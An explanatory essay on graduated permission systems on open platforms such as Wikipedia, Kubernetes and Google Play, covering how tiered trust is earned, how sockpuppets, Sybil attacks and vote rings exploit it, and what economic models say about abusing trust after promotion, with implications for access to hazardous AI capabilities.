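# Graduated permission systems on open platforms, how they fail, and what this implies for access to hazardous AI capabilities

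## What a graduated permission system is

A graduated permission system gives users more powerful permissions in steps, as evidence accumulates that they can be trusted. Websites and software projects that accept contributions from the public often use one. For example, a newcomer to Wikipedia can fix a spelling mistake immediately but cannot delete a page, and a newcomer to an open-source project can propose a change to the code but cannot add it to the product. Each step is called a tier and has its own entry requirements and permissions. An account moves up by gaining standing, which is the trust a platform gives it based on its record, age or verified identity.

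A graduated permission system has five parts. Evidence is whatever the platform counts in a user's favour, such as weeks of activity, accepted work or an identity document. A decision, made by a computer program, a committee or a company, turns that evidence into a promotion. The promotion gives the user certain permissions. Monitoring shows how the user uses them, and removal takes them back. The parts depend on one another, so a platform that watches closely and can undo damage quickly can promote users on weaker evidence than one that can do neither.

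### A new account and a locked page

Suppose someone opens an English Wikipedia account to correct the biography of a politician in the news and finds a padlock at the top of the page. After repeated vandalism, the page was semi-protected by an administrator, an editor whom the community has given the power to block users and to delete and protect pages. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, the newcomer can edit the page directly once the account is "autoconfirmed", which requires at least 10 edits to the site and at least 4 days since the first edit. This requirement is a probation, the period or amount of activity that a platform demands before it grants a permission.

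The four days used to run from registration. Some persistent vandals exploited this by opening accounts, leaving them idle until the time was up and then qualifying after a few minutes of editing. Engineers discussed the problem in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconfigure autoconfirmed group so that account age is counted from first edit*, and since 5 May 2026 the count has started at the first edit. This gives other editors at least some work to judge by the time the four days are up. The thresholds are based more on custom than on measurement. *Again and Again* (2026), by Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, reports that 74 people debated them in the summer of 2026. The discussion ended with no change except to start the count at the first edit, and the editor who closed it noted a general lack of evidence for anything else.

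According to Wikipedia's page on user access levels, the site's software automatically checks the conditions each time a user attempts a restricted action, and allows the action if the account meets them. The software keeps no record that the account was ever promoted. One participant in the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion pointed out an advantage of this: if the community raises the threshold, the new rule also applies to existing accounts, whereas a stored status would let everyone who had already qualified keep their access. If a newcomer cannot wait, an administrator can confirm the account by hand, or the newcomer can propose a correction on the article's discussion page for an established editor to make.

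After promotion, the account can edit the politician's page and every other semi-protected page, about 64,800 of them by the count in Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025). It can also create articles, rename pages and upload files. The ten edits that qualified it for promotion may have been as minor as adding commas.

When Wikipedia promotes users, it gives them more power and monitors them less closely, though monitoring continues. Edit filters compare changes with set criteria, such as swear words or text entirely in capitals, and can warn the user, flag the change or refuse it. A program called ClueBot NG reverts vandalism automatically. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) describes these defences. Several of the filters' warnings no longer apply to autoconfirmed users, who also skip most of the puzzles that keep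 out automated accounts.

Removal is blunt at this tier because the software recalculates autoconfirmed status each time instead of storing it. Administrators have no entry to delete, so they ordinarily block the account. If trouble comes from many accounts at once, an administrator can raise the page to extended confirmed protection. The English Wikipedia automatically gives extended confirmed status to accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits. The software stores this status, so administrators can revoke it, for instance from a user who reached 500 edits by making trivial ones.

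### Tiers on three kinds of platform

Permission systems in open-source projects and app stores have the same five parts, but the details differ. Kubernetes, a large project that makes software for running programs across many computers, publishes its ladder in two documents: *Roles and responsibilities*, written for its documentation team, and the broader *Community membership*. Kubernetes uses its own titles, but its ladder has a common structure. The *ASF Contributor Ladder*, from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, says that the rungs "look mostly the same" from one project to another. The table's app store example is Google Play, the main store for Android phones, whose rules for individual developers appear in Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts*.

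| Platform | Tier | What it requires | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Unregistered or new | Nothing | Editing most pages |
| | Autoconfirmed | 10 edits, and 4 days since the first | Editing semi-protected pages, creating and renaming articles, uploading files |
| | Extended confirmed | 500 edits and 30 days | Editing more tightly protected pages, including many on contentious topics |
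| | Administrator | Extended confirmed status and the community's approval | Blocking users, deleting and protecting pages |
| Open-source project (Kubernetes) | Anyone | An account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a signed contributor agreement before proposing changes | Reporting problems, commenting, proposing changes |
| | Member | Several contributions and two sponsors | Sorting reported problems, giving non-binding reviews |
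| | Reviewer | Some months as a member, a record of reviews and a sponsor | Giving binding reviews in one part of the project |
| | Approver | Some months as a reviewer, a longer record and a nomination | Accepting changes into that part |
| App store (Google Play, new personal account) | Internal testing | Nothing beyond the account | Sending test versions to a small trusted group |
| | Closed testing | Completed app set-up | Testing with a larger group that the developer chooses |
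| | Production | 12 testers for 14 consecutive days, then Google's review | Publishing the app to everyone |

The three platforms collect different kinds of evidence. Wikipedia's lower tiers count edits without regard to their quality. Kubernetes relies on people who have worked with the candidate. Its reviewers and approvers hold power only over the part of the project where they built their record. Google asks about an app's testing, which is at best indirect evidence about the person who wrote it, although the company lists preventing malware and fraud among its reasons for asking.

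### Why open platforms use tiers

Open platforms want contributions from strangers but cannot vet them all in advance. In April 2024 the English Wikipedia had about 2.38 million autoconfirmed accounts, most of them inactive, and 861 volunteer administrators, or one for roughly every 2,800 accounts, according to its page on user access levels. Even with unlimited time, an interviewer would learn little from a stranger with no record. Tiers get around both difficulties by letting newcomers do things that are easy to reverse and treating the results as evidence. This method assumes that mistakes in the lowest tier do little harm and that behaviour there is some guide to behaviour higher up.

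With a driving licence, by contrast, an examiner tests the applicant once, before the first drive alone, and a pass gives access to nearly every road. That makes sense where a first mistake can kill someone. But the examiner has to gather all the evidence beforehand, which takes both sides time and effort, and a person who only wanted to fix one date in an encyclopedia would never apply for a licence to edit it. A platform with no access restrictions loses none of these casual contributors, but other people have to clean up after the bad ones.

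Wikipedia began close to that open end and has added restrictions piecemeal. In December 2005 it stopped unregistered users from creating articles. The same month, after vandalism of the article on George W. Bush, a straw poll approved semi-protection with 96% in favour. Semi-protection would shut out about the newest 1% of accounts, according to *Semi-protection policy passes* (2005), a report in the volunteers' newspaper, The Signpost. A trial in September 2017 barred newly registered users from creating articles as well, and the bar became permanent in April 2018. One administrator quoted by The Signpost (2018) found the difference in workload and the quality of new articles "like night and day". This is the view of someone who did the cleanup, and it leaves out the experience of people the rule turned away, who were not there to describe it.

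Ruprechter and colleagues measured how restricting who can edit a Wikipedia article affects its quality. They took articles for which editors had requested protection between 2013 and 2022, matched those that administrators then protected with similar ones where administrators declined, and compared their quality over time using an automated score. Protection helped articles that were already good, which tended to get worse when left open, and harmed poor ones, which tended to improve when left open. The score reflects an article's structure and text, so it could miss a well-written falsehood, and the comparison covers only pages that had attracted a request. Still, the result fits what one would expect of any access restriction, which protects existing content but also blocks improvements that newcomers might have made. Under 1% of Wikipedia's pages are protected at any time, but these drew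 about 15% of all views in 2022, so Wikipedia gives up newcomers' contributions mainly on pages where many readers would see any damage.

When Google introduced the testing requirement, it set a minimum of 20 testers for two weeks (Android Developers Blog, 2023). Independent developers complained of the burden, and Google later cut the number to 12, as Android Authority reported.

AI developers now face the same design problem, because a model that can help defenders find flaws in software can also help attackers, and the developer initially knows neither. Some developers have responded with trusted access programmes, which relax safeguards or open restricted models for vetted users.

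### Sockpuppets, Sybil attacks and least privilege

All of this assumes that each account represents a different person, which is easy to get around. A sockpuppet is an extra account whose owner hides that they also control another. The typical case on Wikipedia is a banned editor who opens a new account, quickly makes 500 edits and returns to the same dispute with a clean record. Figures compiled for Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition suggest that this is common among the accounts that reach 500 edits fastest. More than a third of the accounts that made 500 edits in their first month were eventually blocked, compared with about 13% of all extended confirmed accounts. Neither figure gives the true share of sockpuppets, because administrators also block people for other reasons and some sockpuppets go undetected.

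A Sybil attack defeats a system that counts identities by creating many false ones. Google requires 12 testers, but a developer who controlled 12 accounts could supply them all without any independent person opening the app. Google can partly defend against this by requiring more testing if the testers used the app too little. The Kubernetes count is harder to fake. A prospective member needs only two sponsors, but they must already be reviewers or approvers, have worked closely with the candidate and come from different companies. An attacker would have to get false identities into those higher tiers before they could vouch for anyone.

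False identities do less harm when each account has fewer permissions. Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the permissions its current task needs. For years, GitHub offered project owners only three levels of access: read, write and admin. An owner who wanted a volunteer to sort incoming bug reports therefore had to let that volunteer change the source code too. In October 2019, GitHub added two levels, which it announced in *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019). One of them, "triage", lets a volunteer sort reports but not change the code. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends it for people who manage reports and discussions without write access. A thief who takes over a triage account can still cause trouble by closing bug reports, but cannot change the code.

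### Permissions earned by conduct, and permissions granted on credentials

Users earn most of the tiers described so far through what they have done on the platform itself. The Apache Software Foundation applies this even between its own projects. Projects invite people who have shown merit to become committers, with write access to the code. Each project chooses its own committers because merit in one does not necessarily carry over to another, and a reputation earned elsewhere does not automatically qualify anyone.

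Other permissions depend on facts that the platform did not observe, such as a person's age, employer, qualifications or legal identity. Wikipedia makes little use of such facts, but event coordinators, who run workshops for newcomers, can temporarily confirm attendees' accounts so that someone with no edits can create an article that day. The coordinator has met the person, and this replaces the usual requirement of ten edits and an account at least four days old.

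Wikipedia combines both kinds of evidence for CheckUser, the permission to see the network addresses behind accounts, which its holders use to find sockpuppets. According to Wikipedia's page on user access levels, candidates must have passed the community review that administrators face, or one like it, and must win the support of the Arbitration Committee, the site's highest panel for disputes. They must also be at least 18 and have signed a confidentiality agreement with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site. The added paperwork makes sense because nobody can make a leaked address private again, whereas any editor can reverse a bad edit. The signed agreement gives the foundation a commitment it can hold the person to.

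Earned permissions suit people who have no credentials or prefer not to show them, and they are based on behaviour close to the behaviour that matters. However, they take time to earn and require a harmless version of the task on which people can prove themselves. Credentials work from the first day and don't require such a task, which makes them attractive where even a beginner's mistake would be serious. But a degree or job title reflects what someone did elsewhere, under different incentives, and capable outsiders may have neither. Credentials can also make bans more effective, because a platform that has checked who someone is has a better chance of keeping them out. If it knows only the account, a banned user may return within the hour under another name.

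## When it pays to earn trust in order to abuse it

A platform that promotes an account because of its record assumes that the person behind it will keep behaving the same way. Someone who wants to misuse a permission can exploit this by behaving well until the platform grants it and then misusing it, which is called abuse after promotion. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this is worthwhile. They model the attacker as someone who weighs drawbacks against gains, which fits a fraudster or a spy better than a bored vandal.

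### Building credibility and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability here, so people build credibility by giving accurate information or doing useful work. Sobel also described when someone benefits from exploiting the reputation they have built. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the idea to politics and pointed out that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, because this brings more opportunities later.

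In their example, a board fills a post in each of five rounds. The safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board every round. The risky candidate is worth 1 in a round when he does what the board wants and 0 when he follows his own agenda. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its aims. For a single round, it would choose the safe candidate, because the risky one is worth only a third on average. But over five rounds, it starts with the risky candidate, who does what it wants for the first three rounds whether or not he shares its aims.

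If the candidate is disloyal, he gets 2 for a round in the post if he behaves and 3 if he betrays the board. Once exposed, he loses the post and gets 1 a round. In round four, betraying the board and waiting are worth the same. If he betrays it, he gets 3, then 1 in the last round, for a total of 4. If he waits, he gets 2, then has an even chance of 3 or 1 in the last round, for an average total of 4. So he betrays the board half the time in round four, and always in round five if he is still in the post, because there are no later rounds to protect.

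The example closely follows *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). In earlier models with a fixed last round, reputation had no effect, because everyone could foresee a betrayal in the last round. That removed the reason to behave well in the round before, and so on back to the start. Kreps and Wilson found that slight uncertainty about a player's motives is enough to make early good behaviour worthwhile.

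In the board's case, one betrayal exposes the candidate permanently, but real abuse is often harder to recognise. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose inside information is sometimes wrong. A dishonest tip can then pass for an honest mistake, so the tipster can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. A programmer who plants a flaw in software can also pass it off as a mistake, since honest programmers often introduce flaws.

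### Why newcomers pay when names are free

An exposed attacker can also start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what this does to a community. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

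If names are permanent, players can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if players can easily change names, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives only if starting again puts a player at a disadvantage. In the solution Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. An established player who cheats and returns under a new name has to go through this again.

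This is hard on honest newcomers. A community could try to spare them by distrusting newcomers only after a veteran has misbehaved, but in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that when such mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues. The loss in their model is modest. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the community loses α/(2−α) of the value of full cooperation, or about 5% when a tenth leave.

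Friedman and Resnick concluded that it is more efficient for newcomers to give veterans something of value than to play for low stakes until they have a reputation. The tiers on Wikipedia and in open-source projects combine the two. Newcomers start with little power, but the corrections and bug reports that count towards promotion benefit everyone else, which a waiting period alone would not.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for each name, but people value money differently. If a dollar matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones, a fee that deters rich cheats will keep poor players out altogether. The best available fee often excludes some people and still fails to deter the richest. The same objection applies to probation, which takes time rather than money. Making 500 edits is a heavy burden for a volunteer with an hour a week to spare, but a paid attacker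 can make them during working hours.

Their preferred solution was to let each person have only one name per community, without revealing who is behind it. They compared the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. An applicant seals her chosen pseudonym inside and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter inside. She can then prove that the intermediary approved her pseudonym, although the intermediary never saw it. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, discusses current tools with the same purpose, including "proof of personhood", which aims to show that an account belongs to a distinct human without naming them.

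### One attacker, many accounts

All of these schemes need an authority to check that each person gets only one name. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to enforce this limit without one. If a computer on a network knows two others only through their messages, it can either test for itself whether they are separate machines or rely on others to vouch for them.

To show that identities belong to separate machines, a test has to require something one machine could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the minimum computing power can still pass as ten machines. If the tests take place one after another, the attacker can reuse the same equipment for each and pass as any number of machines. Similarly, if three accepted identities can vouch for a fourth, an attacker who controls three can bring in as many more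 as they like.

Douceur's proofs are about computers, but probation has the same weakness because accounts go through it at different times. A requirement of 500 edits adds work for each account but doesn't limit how many accounts one person can build up. A waiting period doesn't even add work, because a hundred accounts can age during the same 30 days as one.

Douceur concluded that a network needs a trusted authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* objects that he gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive for a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

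### The attacker's condition

A short calculation shows when an attacker gains by earning promotion and then abusing it. The probation lasts T equal periods, such as months, and good behaviour costs the attacker c in each period, mainly in time or wages. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the attacker's patience. If δ is 0.99 a month, the attacker values $100 next month at $99 today.

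The attacker pays c at the start of every period, and later payments weigh less. In today's money the total is c + cδ + cδ² and so on up to cδ^(T−1), which adds up to c(1−δ^T)/(1−δ). The reward comes only after T periods, so its value today shrinks by a factor of δ^T. It also depends on two uncertain events. The platform promotes the account with probability q, and someone stops the abuse with probability p, which leaves a chance of 1−p that it succeeds. If success is worth G to the attacker, abuse pays when

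δ^T · q · (1−p) · G > c(1−δ^T)/(1−δ)

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the cost of the probation. For a perfectly patient attacker, with δ equal to 1, the cost is c times T.

The English Wikipedia requires 500 edits for extended confirmed status. The other figures in this example are assumptions. At two minutes an edit, the work takes almost 17 hours, and at $20 an hour it costs about $333. Discounting hardly matters over a month. If the attacker has a 90% chance of getting the status and a 50% chance of being stopped afterwards, abuse is profitable on average when a successful attack would gain more than about $740. That would deter many pranksters, but not someone a company is paying several thousand dollars to clean up its article. The result depends heavily on the assumed two minutes per edit. If a language model could make acceptable edits for a cent each, the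 500 edits would cost $5 and the threshold would fall to about $11.

An employer might instead pay an attacker to contribute to a software project for two years, roughly as long as the person behind the xz backdoor spent gaining trust. The table shows how the threshold changes with the length of probation, assuming a cost of $5,000 a month, a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a 50% chance of promotion and a 50% chance of being stopped.

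| Length of probation | Cost to the attacker, in today's money | Gain above which abuse pays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $29,000 | $124,000 |
| 1 year | $57,000 | $256,000 |
| 2 years | $107,000 | $546,000 |
| 4 years | $191,000 | $1.24 million |

Each extension of the probation deters only the attackers whose gain lies between the old threshold and the new one. Doubling it from two years to four would deter someone who hoped to make $1 million, but not someone who expected $10 million from secret access to a large number of computers. To deter that person, the project would need a probation of almost 15 years, or about 42 years if the attacker were perfectly patient. Hardly any honest volunteers would wait that long, though they would face the same probation.

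In this example, better detection raises the threshold more than a longer probation does. If the project kept the two-year probation but raised the chance of stopping the abuse from 50% to 90%, the threshold would rise to about $2.7 million, more than twice the threshold with a four-year probation.

### What good conduct proves

Even if probation deters few serious attackers, it might still help a platform recognise them if they behave differently enough from honest people. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, the candidate would complete three faultless rounds whether or not he was honest, so watching them leaves the board exactly as unsure of him as it was at the start.

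Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how probation changes the share of attackers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a permission and 1% of them are attackers. If 90% of the attackers but only 50% of the honest applicants complete the probation, the platform promotes 90 attackers and 4,950 honest people, and the attackers' share rises from 1% to about 1.8%. If both groups passed at the same rate, the share would stay at 1%, and passing would not help distinguish attackers from honest users. In general, the ratio of attackers to honest users among those promoted equals the ratio among applicants, multiplied by the attackers' pass rate and divided by the honest users' pass rate.

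These pass rates are invented, and a platform would struggle to measure the real ones because an undiscovered attacker looks like an honest user. But attackers would plausibly pass more often, because they have studied the rules and have a strong reason to finish, while many honest newcomers lose interest or make beginners' mistakes.

Honest people can make their behaviour less informative by protecting their reputations. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person she advises but fears seeming biased. This fear gives her a reason to lie, and if she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information. A sincere newcomer to Wikipedia may likewise avoid contested articles to keep a clean record. An attacker would probably do the same, so the platform could not tell the two apart by their records.

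The evidence is also weak when the stakes are much lower during probation than after permission is granted. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes this problem in online trading, where a seller can build a reputation through small honest sales and then cheat on a large one. Fixing commas to earn permission to edit a politician's biography follows the same pattern.

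One remedy is to ask for several kinds of evidence at once. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) models attackers who know the rules and must use resources for each trick. Its defence requires good results on every signal, so faking one brings little benefit. A platform could require a record of work, a sponsor and a verified identity. But each extra requirement also turns away honest applicants, and it lowers the attackers' share of promotions only if it stops a larger proportion of attackers than of honest applicants.

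### What a platform still gains from probation

The first benefit is the work the risky candidate does. With Salonen and Wiberg's numbers, the board can expect about 4.2 from him over the five rounds, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Even if he is disloyal, the board gets about 3.9 on average, because he has to serve it well before he can betray it. However, a betrayal in this example can at most make one round worthless, while a single abuse on a real platform can do more damage than years of good work can make up for.

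Probation also filters out people who are in a hurry. If only 10% of attackers had the patience to finish, instead of 90%, the platform in the Bayes example would promote 10 attackers alongside its 4,950 honest users, and attackers' share of promoted users would fall to 0.2%. Such impatience is probably more typical of casual vandals and spammers than of paid professionals.

Finally, time gives other users a chance to notice something wrong, such as two accounts that always support each other. Monitoring can continue after promotion, and computer simulations suggest that it works well against repeated abuse. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated participants in a computer-chip supply chain who behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then maliciously for the next 500,000. They gained no long-term advantage, because the system kept updating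 their reputations. *ReDS* (2012) tested attackers on a file-finding network who alternate between good and bad behaviour, and who lose chances to attack while they rebuild their reputations. When the network learned quickly and strongly favoured reputable machines, it effectively never chose an attacker again after the first attack.

That first attack still succeeded, though. One failed file search does little harm, so a network can tolerate it and learn from it. A platform cannot rely on the same method for a permission that someone needs to abuse only once to do serious harm, such as the power to publish a software update that millions of computers install automatically.

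### People who change after promotion

The attacker's condition describes someone who planned the abuse from the start. Other people join in good faith and change later, perhaps because of a quarrel, a bribe or a threat. Some Wikipedia administrators, for instance, turned to controversial topics only after their promotion. Probation cannot detect intentions that people form after it ends.

*The Trust-Building Game* (2025) models players whose behaviour depends on how much trust they currently have, whereas most earlier theories gave each player a fixed hidden character, good or bad. In the 2025 model, players work to earn more trust only while they have less than a certain amount. A user who becomes careless after promotion may therefore have less reason to try, and may never have had a hidden plan.

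People who decide to abuse trust only after earning it have already completed probation, so the effort it took no longer deters them. They compare the expected gain, (1−p)·G, with the value of the standing they might lose. A long probation can help here, because standing that took two years to earn is hard to replace. Dues work the same way in Friedman and Resnick's model, where they discourage veterans from sacrificing a good reputation.

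The condition also covers only one abuse. An attacker who has a 10% chance of being caught each time, and can continue until caught, will succeed nine times on average. Abuse that passes for honest error, as in Benabou and Laroque's model, can therefore be worth much more than the formula implies. But the formula also leaves out any punishment beyond losing the account. A platform that knows a user's legal identity may be able to sue or call the police, and an attacker would have to subtract that risk from the expected gain.

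Some gains, such as a spy's access to a rival government's computers, are hard to express in money. The attacker's gain can also be far smaller than the harm. Someone might earn $1,000 from an abuse that costs other people $1 million, so a platform deciding whom to promote has to consider its users' losses as well as the attacker's profit.

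## Permissions granted automatically for time and activity

In the simplest kind of probation, software grants a permission when an account reaches a fixed threshold, such as a certain age or number of edits, and nobody judges the applicant. The threshold is usually public, so honest newcomers and people who plan to abuse the permission both know what they have to reach.

### What the software counts

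The English Wikipedia grants autoconfirmed status after ten edits and four days, and extended confirmed status after 500 edits and 30 days. Besides the permissions described in the first section, extended confirmed status gives access to a tool for translating articles from other languages, according to Wikipedia's page on user access levels, and about 70,000 accounts had the status in April 2024. The quality of edits matters little to the count, and even edits to pages that administrators have since deleted count towards the first ten. Wikipedia sets higher thresholds where it sees more risk, so people with permission to edit through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, need 100 edits and 90 days to become autoconfirmed.

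Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, bases permissions on other users' approval instead. On its largest site, Stack Overflow, programmers vote on one another's questions and answers, and each upvote earns the author ten points of "reputation". Users with 2,000 points have long been able to edit other people's posts without review, and those with 3,000 have been able to vote to close questions. At the highest levels, users get many of the moderators' tools.

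Discourse, a program that many organisations use to run forums, also counts reading. By default, newcomers leave the lowest of its five trust levels after opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes on them. They can then send private messages and report posts. Users who visit on at least half of the last 100 days and meet several other targets can rename and move other people's topics. They lose these permissions if their activity drops, whereas extended confirmed status on Wikipedia does not expire. Only the forum's staff can grant the top level.

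### Trivial edits, dormant accounts and traded votes

Someone can reach the 500 edits needed for extended confirmed status by adding a comma to each of 500 articles, because a comma counts as much as a new paragraph. Administrators can revoke the status for this, but only after somebody notices and reviews the edits. People can also still keep dormant accounts ready, even though Wikipedia now counts the four days from an account's first edit. They can make one edit from each account, wait four days, and make the other nine edits on whichever account they need.

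Points that depend on other people's votes are harder to collect alone, so users trade votes. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) identifies six kinds of manipulation, based on 1,697 posts from the sites where users discuss how Stack Exchange works. Users most often mentioned voting rings, whose members upvote one another's posts. One contributor described students from a single university who had created dozens of accounts. Some accounts posted terrible questions, others answered them with mostly plagiarised text, and the group upvoted the posts.

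Other users collected two points at a time by making meaningless corrections to other people's posts. Some offered a reward for the best answer to a question and then gave the reward to a friend. Users can also manipulate the system to lower a rival's standing, for instance by voting down the rival's best posts in revenge.

If ten accounts each posted 23 answers and upvoted all the others' answers, each would earn 2,070 points, enough to edit without review, even though no outsider had judged their work. One of Stack Overflow's defences against this is an automatic daily check that cancels votes when one user votes for many of another's posts within a short time. One user lost 1,820 points in a day this way.

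Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tried to find rings using public data. They linked users who had answered each other's questions and looked for groups with no links to anyone else. The most successful version flagged groups whose members had answered one another at least eight times, always within 24 hours. It picked out 111 users in 37 groups, and Stack Overflow had cancelled votes for 73% of them. A cruder method flagged anyone whose score had risen faster than average. Stack Overflow had cancelled votes for only 7% of a sample of those users, and most of the others seemed to be unusually active.

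These percentages are rough, because Stack Overflow also cancels votes when a voter closes their account for innocent reasons, and a ring it never noticed would count as a false alarm. Stack Overflow had cancelled votes for every member in only 54% of the 37 groups. If the groups were rings, many participants kept their points and the permissions that came with them.

### Activity just before and after a threshold

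People who break no rules may also change their behaviour as they approach a threshold. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow's badges, which appear beside a user's name but give no extra power. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) examined two badges, one earned for 300 votes of any kind and the other for 600 votes on questions. On average, people voted much more in the days before they earned a badge, then almost immediately returned to near their usual level. Those approaching the second badge also voted less on answers, so some of their extra effort replaced other useful work.

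Part of this pattern is a statistical illusion. To average many people's records, researchers line them up on the day each person earned the badge. Even someone with steady habits is more likely to cast the 600th vote on a busy day than on a quiet one, so the average rises around that day whether or not anyone was trying for the badge. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) allowed for this in a study of 6,916 people who earned the 600-vote badge. About 20% sharply increased their voting beforehand, and most of these people almost stopped voting afterward. More than 40% did not respond to the badge. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues, 2020) examined editing and voting on three Stack Exchange sites and also found heavy contributors whom badges did not affect.

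If permissions affect users the way badges do, some users' records will be least typical just when the software promotes them. The effect could be stronger, since a permission is more useful than a badge. A 500-edit requirement does not distinguish between users who took three years to meet it and users who hurried, although Wikipedia eventually blocks an unusually large share of the fastest accounts.

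Platforms may also use thresholds to encourage work, and the threshold that encourages the most work may not be the best one for screening. In one of Anderson and colleagues' simulations, a user who would normally do a task five times did it most when the badge required doing it 75 times. Two rewards at different thresholds also produced more work than two at the same threshold, which is a reason to have several tiers even if none of them keeps out an attacker.

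### The Israel-Palestine restriction

Wikipedia created extended confirmed status mainly to enforce rulings in its most bitter disputes. In November 2015 its Arbitration Committee barred accounts that were less than 30 days old or had fewer than 500 edits from editing about the Arab-Israeli conflict. The software began granting the status automatically the following year. A banned editor who wanted to return to the topic under a new name first had to spend several hours editing other topics.

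In 2024 the committee opened its fifth case on the topic, and one participant submitted an analysis of 12 long discussions about the article on Zionism. According to Bri (2024), in the Signpost report *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, the analysis found "major problems with sockpuppetry". Newcomers can do little more than request edits on such discussion pages, so the sockpuppets in these debates had presumably made the 500 edits required to take part.

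Other people had help qualifying. In a separate case about coordination outside Wikipedia, the committee accused editors of "encouraging other users to game the extended confirmed restriction", The Jerusalem Post reported. It banned one editor in that case in December 2024. It banned two more in April 2025 after reviewing a 244-page dossier about a pro-Palestinian group's chat server, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). Jewish Journal had itself published the dossier.

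The committee decided the main case in January 2025 and barred eight editors from the topic. The Jerusalem Post counted six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. The misconduct included repeatedly undoing other people's changes, insulting them and misrepresenting sources. Requiring a minimum number of edits doesn't prevent any of this, and experienced editors may be better at some of it than newcomers.

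The decision also created the "balanced editing restriction", which administrators can place on individual users. In any 30-day period, a restricted user may make no more than a third of their edits on pages about the conflict (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). The count covers articles, drafts and the discussion pages of both. Administrators can restrict someone who concentrates heavily on the topic even if that person has broken no conduct rule.

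An attacker has to meet the 500-edit requirement only once, before promotion, while the cap requires extra work for as long as the attacker stays active. A restricted user who wants to make 100 edits about the conflict in a month has to make at least 200 elsewhere. However, those 200 can be as trivial as the original 500, and someone who makes 3,000 edits a month could still make 1,000 of them about the conflict. The cap also applies only to accounts that administrators have singled out, so a new sockpuppet escapes it until somebody notices the account.

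There is little evidence of how the cap has worked since. Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* page lists a request to clarify the cap dated 6 April 2025, less than three months after the decision. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of sockpuppetry or disputes in the topic before and after the cap. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, complains in *Damage Done* (2026) that banned editors' work remains unreviewed. The group is a party to the dispute, since Wikipedia's editors decided in 2024 that it was not a reliable source on the conflict. Its complaint also concerns edits from before the bans, which a cap on future edits could not fix.

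### Finding sockpuppets

Wikipedia still relies mostly on people to find sockpuppets after they pass the threshold. An editor who suspects that one person runs several accounts presents the evidence to an administrator. The administrator may also check technical logs, and suspends the accounts if the case is convincing.

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tested software that could help detect sockpuppet accounts. They collected 23,610 past investigations, including the short notes that editors attach to their changes. They trained a model on thousands of these cases so that it could learn a new writer's habits quickly. In each test case, the model was trained on notes from one sockpuppet account, then used to distinguish notes by the same person's other accounts from those of unrelated editors. It was significantly more precise than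 a model trained on all the old cases pooled together.

The task remains difficult because the notes are short and a careful person can change their style. The model was also trained only on sockpuppets that Wikipedia had caught, and the people running those may have been less careful than others.

The test was also easier than real use because the researchers aimed for two notes by unrelated editors for each one by a sockpuppet, and sockpuppets are much rarer in practice. Suppose a program catches 90% of sockpuppets and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts. If a third of the accounts it checks are sockpuppets, 90% of the accounts it flags will be sockpuppets, but if only 1% are, that share falls to about 15%. Such a program could suggest accounts for an administrator to examine, but it would be unfair to let it block them automatically.

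### What thresholds cost honest users

As the first section described, Ruprechter and colleagues compared 24,154 matched pairs of articles and found that protection helps good articles and harms poor ones. Among the weakest quarter of articles, a week's protection lowered the quality score by about 4% of a standard deviation, though most of these articles had caught up by week 12. Among the best quarter, a week's protection had raised the score by about 6% of a standard deviation by then. These effects are small, but most of the protections were also short, and the score measures only the article, not the loss of newcomers who found the page locked and never came back.

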